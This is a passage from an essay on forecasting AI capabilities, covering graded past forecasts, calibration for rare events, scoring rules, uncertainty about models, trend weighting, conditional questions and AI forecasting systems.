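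By Todd's figures, *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. However, its most extreme predictions are about 2027, so its accuracy over the first sixteen months doesn't yet test them.

### Forecasts that were too fast

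Several well-known people in AI have predicted milestones that did not arrive on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent forecasts. By September, it counted four of the five settled ones as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
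- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.

The only success was Yudkowsky's forecast in his disagreement with Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad. Five forecasts are too few for a meaningful success rate, especially since the site chooses the "loudest" ones and uses AI models to check its verdicts. Some verdicts also depend on wording. The AI Futures Project predicted that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025 and later judged that prediction fairly accurate, but the site counted Altman's similar forecast as a miss.

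Revenue forecasts have also occasionally been too high. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the 2024 forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which included AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. The highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached the forecast level in July, so on that measure the forecast was only months late.

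A longer record is more mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals are weak evidence about calibration because they don't account for how likely each event seemed beforehand.

### Should forecasters raise all their estimates?

AI progress has outpaced forecasts more in some areas than in others. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten forecasts in August and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of forecast, while video and logistics were roughly on track. AI had earned a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and could finish a Pokémon game, but nobody seemed to have used it to plan a whole wedding.

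A 40% correction would have improved some forecasts in the 2025 survey and worsened others. If respondents had expected gains 40% larger, measured in log odds from the scores at the start of the survey, their error would have fallen from 20 percentage points to 10 on Cybench and from 13 to 1 on OSWorld, but grown from 7 to 13 on SWE-bench. Their FrontierMath forecast would have gone from almost exactly right to 32 points too high. If the FrontierMath gain is measured from o3's 24% instead, the corrected forecast would have been only 7 points too high, so the effect of the correction also depends on the choice of starting score.

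The number of misses also exaggerates the evidence of bias. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and time horizons all rise with general ability, and revenue partly does too, so forecasts of them tend to miss together. Ten unbiased forecasts with normally distributed errors would all be too low 1 time in 1,024 if the errors were independent, but 1 time in 11 if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5. Most of the recent forecasts also cover the same period of fast growth, so they test only one change in the trend.

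Todd's main explanation for his errors fits this account. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. On the ECI, the older trend was about 6 points a year and the newer one about 14. The choice matters a lot over eighteen months:

| Assumed trend | Gain in 18 months | Error if the fast trend continues | Error if the slow trend returns |
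|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 6 points a year | 9 points | 12 too low | None |
| Halfway, 10 points a year | 15 points | 6 too low | 6 too high |
| Fast, 14 points a year | 21 points | None | 12 too high |

If both trends seemed equally likely, the halfway forecast was a reasonable average, even though it would be wrong whichever trend continued. The fast trend continued, so nearly every forecast based on that average was too low.

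A forecaster who now uses 14 points a year has already corrected this mistake. Raising that estimate by 40% because past gains were 40% larger than forecast would correct the same mistake twice, giving 19.6 points a year. Progress could be that fast, but the forecaster would need separate evidence to predict it, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Todd says he had made the correction by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then improved. But LEAP's time-horizon forecasts were still too low in spring 2026, which is a good reason to adjust that panel's short-range forecasts upwards.

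The case for adjusting forecasts of AGI or an intelligence explosion is weaker. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, so benchmark accuracy did not show whose long-range view was better. Cotra also chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Cotra therefore doesn't think that reaching those milestones early should automatically raise the odds of more extreme outcomes.

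Forecasters who raise their estimates can still give intervals that are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and had them give intervals that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) found that for one question about competitive programming, no possible answer would fall within more than half of the intervals. Carlini saw similar overconfidence on every question.

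## How can such a forecast be calibrated when the trend is uncertain?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Everyday questions provide plenty of data to check this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened in 12 fields, although some high-stakes areas showed a systematic bias. No such record exists for jumps and plateaus in AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

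### Rare events give little feedback

Suppose a forecaster gives 20 independent events a 5% chance each, and none happens. This outcome has a 36% chance if the true rate is 5% (0.95²⁰) and a 12% chance if it is 10% (0.9²⁰). It is therefore only about three times as likely at 5% as at 10%, so a forecaster who had underestimated the risk by half could easily look well calibrated.

It takes roughly 300 independent forecasts to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate with a one-in-twenty risk of error either way, and about 1,500 to distinguish 1% from 2%, but a question like "Will the ECI jump by at least a year's progress this year?" resolves only once a year.

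Forecasters can collect answers faster by asking many questions at once, but questions about AI often share causes. In this invented example, 20 events each have a 10% chance. In the last column, they all depend on one breakthrough, which itself has a 10% chance. Each event has an 82% chance with the breakthrough and a 2% chance without it, which still averages 10%:

| | Independent events | Events with a shared cause |
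|---|---|---|
| Average number that happen | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none happens | 12% | 60% |
| Chance that at least half happen | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 10 |

If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 10% chance, and all of them depend on the same breakthrough, the results can mislead even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Usually none of the events would happen, and the forecaster would seem to have exaggerated the risk. One time in ten, most of them would happen together, and the forecaster would seem to have badly underestimated it. The results show little more than whether the breakthrough happened, so they are closer to one test of calibration than to twenty.

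### Two ways to score a rare event

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower is better on both, and on both a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest probability. But they treat small probabilities very differently:

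| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier penalty only 2% larger than a forecast of 1% does, because both penalties are close to the maximum of 1. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is 50% larger, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty.

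The two scores differ in the same way on average. If the true rate is 5%, forecasting 0.1% adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier score, about as much as forecasting 45% for a fair coin toss. On the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first mistake is 29 times as large as for the second. The logarithmic score is therefore the better check on overconfidence about unlikely events, though a single event can dominate a forecaster's whole record.

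Neither score penalizes a forecaster for giving too low a probability until an event happens. If a contest ends after 20 questions without an event, a forecaster who says 0.1% each time beats one who says 5% on both scores, even if 5% is closer to the true probability. On the logarithmic score, a single event cancels the lead from about 78 uneventful questions.

### When the model may be wrong

If a forecasting model gives a 2% chance of a jump, that is the chance assuming the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't:

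total probability = model's answer × P(model is sound) + answer otherwise × P(model is not sound)

They developed this for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders. In their example, a report's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

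AI forecasts involve larger probabilities, but the same thing happens. Suppose a model says 2%, a forecaster trusts it 80%, and the forecaster would say 15% without it:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 1.6% + 3% = 4.6%

Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the model's own answer would change little: if it said 0.2% instead of 2%, the total would still be 3.2%. The other two inputs matter more:

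| Trust in the model | 5% otherwise | 15% otherwise | 30% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 16% |

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about a model can generally lower a probability as well as raise it, but if the model gives an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher. The reverse holds for a probability close to 100%. So if a model gives a 97% chance that the trend will continue, doubt about the model should make both a jump and a plateau more likely. For a forecast near the middle, such as the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% for TED-AI before 2028, doubt could move the figure either way.

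Error rates in other published and professional work can help us judge how much to trust a forecasting model. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in around 88% of them. AI forecasting models depend on much more guesswork than a typical medical paper, so 80% trust is fairly generous.

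Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the question into the theory, the model built on it, and the calculation. For AI, the theory might be that capabilities depend on effective compute, and the model might be a particular curve. The calculation could contain a bug, like the one that exaggerated the speed-up in the old *AI 2027* model. A forecaster who is 93% sure of each part should be only about 80% sure of the result, because 0.93³ is about 0.80.

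The theory and the model only have to be good enough for the forecast they are used to make. A straight line through past ECI scores may predict the next quarter's scores well but still be useless for estimating the chance of a jump within three years.

The formula also shows how far trust in the model should fall after a surprise. If the event with a 4.6% chance happens, trust should drop from 80% to 35%, because only 1.6 of those 4.6 percentage points came from the case where the model is sound. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures later implied. Starting from 80% trust and using the same 15%, that result would cut trust in the model to about half, assuming METR's figures are right.

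A second model can restore some confidence if it is independent of the first. If each has a 20% chance of being unsound, there is only a 4% chance that both are. Models that extrapolate the same time horizons could easily be unsound together, so agreement between them adds much less confidence.

### Where the 15% could come from

The 15% is the chance of a jump if the model turns out to be useless. Forecasters could base this estimate on several things, none of them very satisfactory.

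- **Older technologies.** The AI Impacts study gave a rough figure of 13% a year. That is probably too high for jumps as large as those in the study, because of how the researchers chose their trends, but it leaves out jumps of only a year or two.
- **Earlier forecasting errors.** In Steinhardt's comparison, later forecasts made very high benchmark scores five to ten times as likely as the superforecasters had. A forecaster with a similar record might choose a figure well above 15%.
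- **Other people's forecasts.** Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, but that was for a scenario in 2030, not a jump within a year. If they relied on the same trend as the model, their answer also says little about what happens when that trend fails.

Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes that intelligence analysts instead start from the base rate and adjust it using their judgement of the particular case. How far they adjust depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, their expertise and how predictable the subject is. An analyst who starts at a base rate of 15% and moves four fifths of the way to their own estimate of 2% also arrives at 4.6%. The evidence on AI jumps is recent and the subject is hard to predict, so under this rule the analyst should probably move less than four fifths of the way.

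Nobody can estimate the 15% precisely, so a range is more honest than a single number. With 80% trust, replacing the 15% with any figure from 5% to 30% gives a total between 2.6% and 7.6%. Publishing "3 to 8%" along with the inputs lets readers substitute their own inputs.

### Per cent or odds?

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated long-term risks to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

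In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader suggested separating their effects by giving examples of tiny probabilities in per cent and everyday examples as odds. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even an effect a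 thousand times smaller would matter a great deal.

The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its chance once someone asks them to think about it. A survey that asks about a sudden jump could therefore inflate respondents' estimates of its probability.

Most forecasts of a sudden jump in AI capabilities fall between 1% and 20%. In that range, the wording of the question probably affects answers less than it does in forecasts of extinction. Researchers could easily check this by asking half of a survey panel for a percentage and the other half for odds, then counting the difference between the two groups' answers as part of the uncertainty.

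### Questions without a clear answer

People can score a forecast only if they agree on what happened. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for AI. It describes a partial solution from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index. For a plateau, the questions might be whether the ECI gains less than 5 points in a year, whether time horizons take more than a year to double, and whether scores stop rising on tests with a fixed budget. No single flawed measure would then decide the result, but writing the questions takes more work, and answering several similar ones is dull.

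Forecasters can also use a proxy. To learn whether a threefold acceleration would transform society, METR (2025) asked survey respondents about unprecedented rises in world energy use as a sign of very rapid growth, and about unprecedented falls in energy use or COVID-scale disasters as signs of instability. These signs are easy to check, but energy use might not change until years after a jump in capabilities.

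Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of accurate forecasters, so it doesn't need a known outcome. In a randomised experiment, it produced forecasts about as accurate as Brier scoring did. However, it would reward two panels for sharing a blind spot, and this is a serious weakness in a field where most groups have made the same mistake.

Sometimes only an AI company has the answer, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Outsiders also have to consider why a company published something. Suppose a company would report signs of an acceleration 80% of the time if the acceleration were real, and 40% of the time if it weren't, because some internal measure usually looks good. Its report would then only double the odds that the acceleration is real.

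Sarma and colleagues call AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a discontinuity. They want companies to track it in a standard format, but expect each company to resist being the only one to share it, since doing so could help its competitors or attract regulation. They therefore suggest voluntary industry commitments or agreements arranged with governments.

### A weight for each trend

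When several curves fit the same data, a forecaster can average them into one trend or give each its own weight. Both methods can give the same central forecast, but averaging hides the tails. Suppose a slow trend of 6 ECI points a year and a fast one of 14 are equally likely, and that yearly gains vary around the true trend with a standard deviation of 3 points:

| Gain in one year | Single averaged trend of 10 points | Half the weight on each trend |
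|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 points | 2.3% | 12.6% |
| 4 to 16 points | 95.4% | 74.7% |
| More than 16 points | 2.3% | 12.6% |

The expected gain is 10 points in both columns, but weighting the trends separately makes each extreme more than five times as likely as averaging them does. A forecaster who used the averaged trend would badly underestimate the chances of unusually fast or unusually slow progress.

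Separate weights also make disagreements clearer. Two forecasters might agree about what each trend would bring, but one might give the fast trend a weight of 20% and the other 60%. They can update their weights as results come in. A gain of 13 points in the first year would raise a 50% weight on the fast trend to over 90%. Forecasters should also account for doubt about the model by giving "none of these" its own weight, since the true path may not be on anyone's list.

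### Near-term and conditional questions

Forecasters who can't wait to see whether a jump happens can look for earlier events that would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 AI-risk questions about such events. A conditional tree links these questions and shows how the final forecast would change with each answer.

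For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of a jump in 2028 and a 20% chance that AI will lead most AI research by the end of 2027. If AI did lead most research, the forecaster would raise the chance of a jump to 30%. The chance if AI doesn't must then be 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A forecaster who gives 30% and 10% instead has contradicted the original forecast, and can find the mistake without waiting for 2028.

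Near-term accuracy doesn't always show who is right about unlikely, extreme outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that they did about equally well overall, which gives little reason to prefer either extinction forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary tournaments a poor fit for such questions because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

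Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason. A government can't learn from a 20% chance of some event whether its own decisions would change that chance, so they suggest asking how timelines would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily identify a cause. A plateau may well be more likely if investment in AI stops growing in 2028, but investors may have held back because progress had already stalled. To estimate the effect of investment itself, a forecaster would have to compare cases that were otherwise alike.

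### Putting forecasts on record

A forecast is easier to judge if its author records the measure, its version, the threshold and the deadline before the next release. Epoch AI has revised both the ECI and FrontierMath, and such revisions could change what a threshold means.

*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions. The database ranks people by the Wilson score, which adjusts for small samples. Tabarrok came first among individuals, ahead of the economist Bryan Caplan, who was more accurate but had made fewer predictions. Twenty forecasts can prove little, because if none of the 20 events happens, the 95% Wilson interval for their true rate still extends to 16%. Tabarrok warns that the AI sometimes counts comments on current events as predictions.

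Sarma and colleagues also want decision-makers to set triggers in advance for reconsidering their plans. Their examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. In November 2026 the best 50% time horizons were about one working week, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, so neither trigger had clearly been met. Anyone who wants to use these triggers should decide now what evidence would show that they have been met.

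### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to help with some of this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were about level with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models kept improving.

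*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct contest on Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. But a team of all 274 bots lost by 12, so adding more bots didn't improve the result.

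Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price. After a correction for the number of forecasters, none of the 527 tested by 11 August did better than repeating that price. Two came close, including the superforecasters' median. Few markets cover jumps in AI capabilities, so someone forecasting them would usually have no price to copy.

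All these results concern questions with short deadlines and clear answers. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts he spoke to still rated AI below top superforecasters on them. To test whether AI can forecast cause and effect, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, expects these flaws to shrink.

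Forecasters have had trouble predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. One such miss proves little, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but most earlier errors also underestimated AI progress.

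People who forecast AI capabilities well may not forecast other subjects as well. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, held up much better than the political and cultural ones. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly shape how AI develops. If so, forecasters with good records on benchmarks could still misjudge the chance of deliberate pacing.

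AI forecasters can answer far more questions than a human panel, including the same question in several wordings. The Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard in September 2026 that takes the median forecast of four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that these models' estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and nobody can score those estimates for decades.

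The same dashboard includes a forecast that will be settled much sooner, for the top ECI score on 10 March 2027. On 10 September, the models' median forecast was 176. Epoch AI's trend line implies about 172 or 173, so the models forecast somewhat faster progress than the trend. Two months after that forecast, Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 174.
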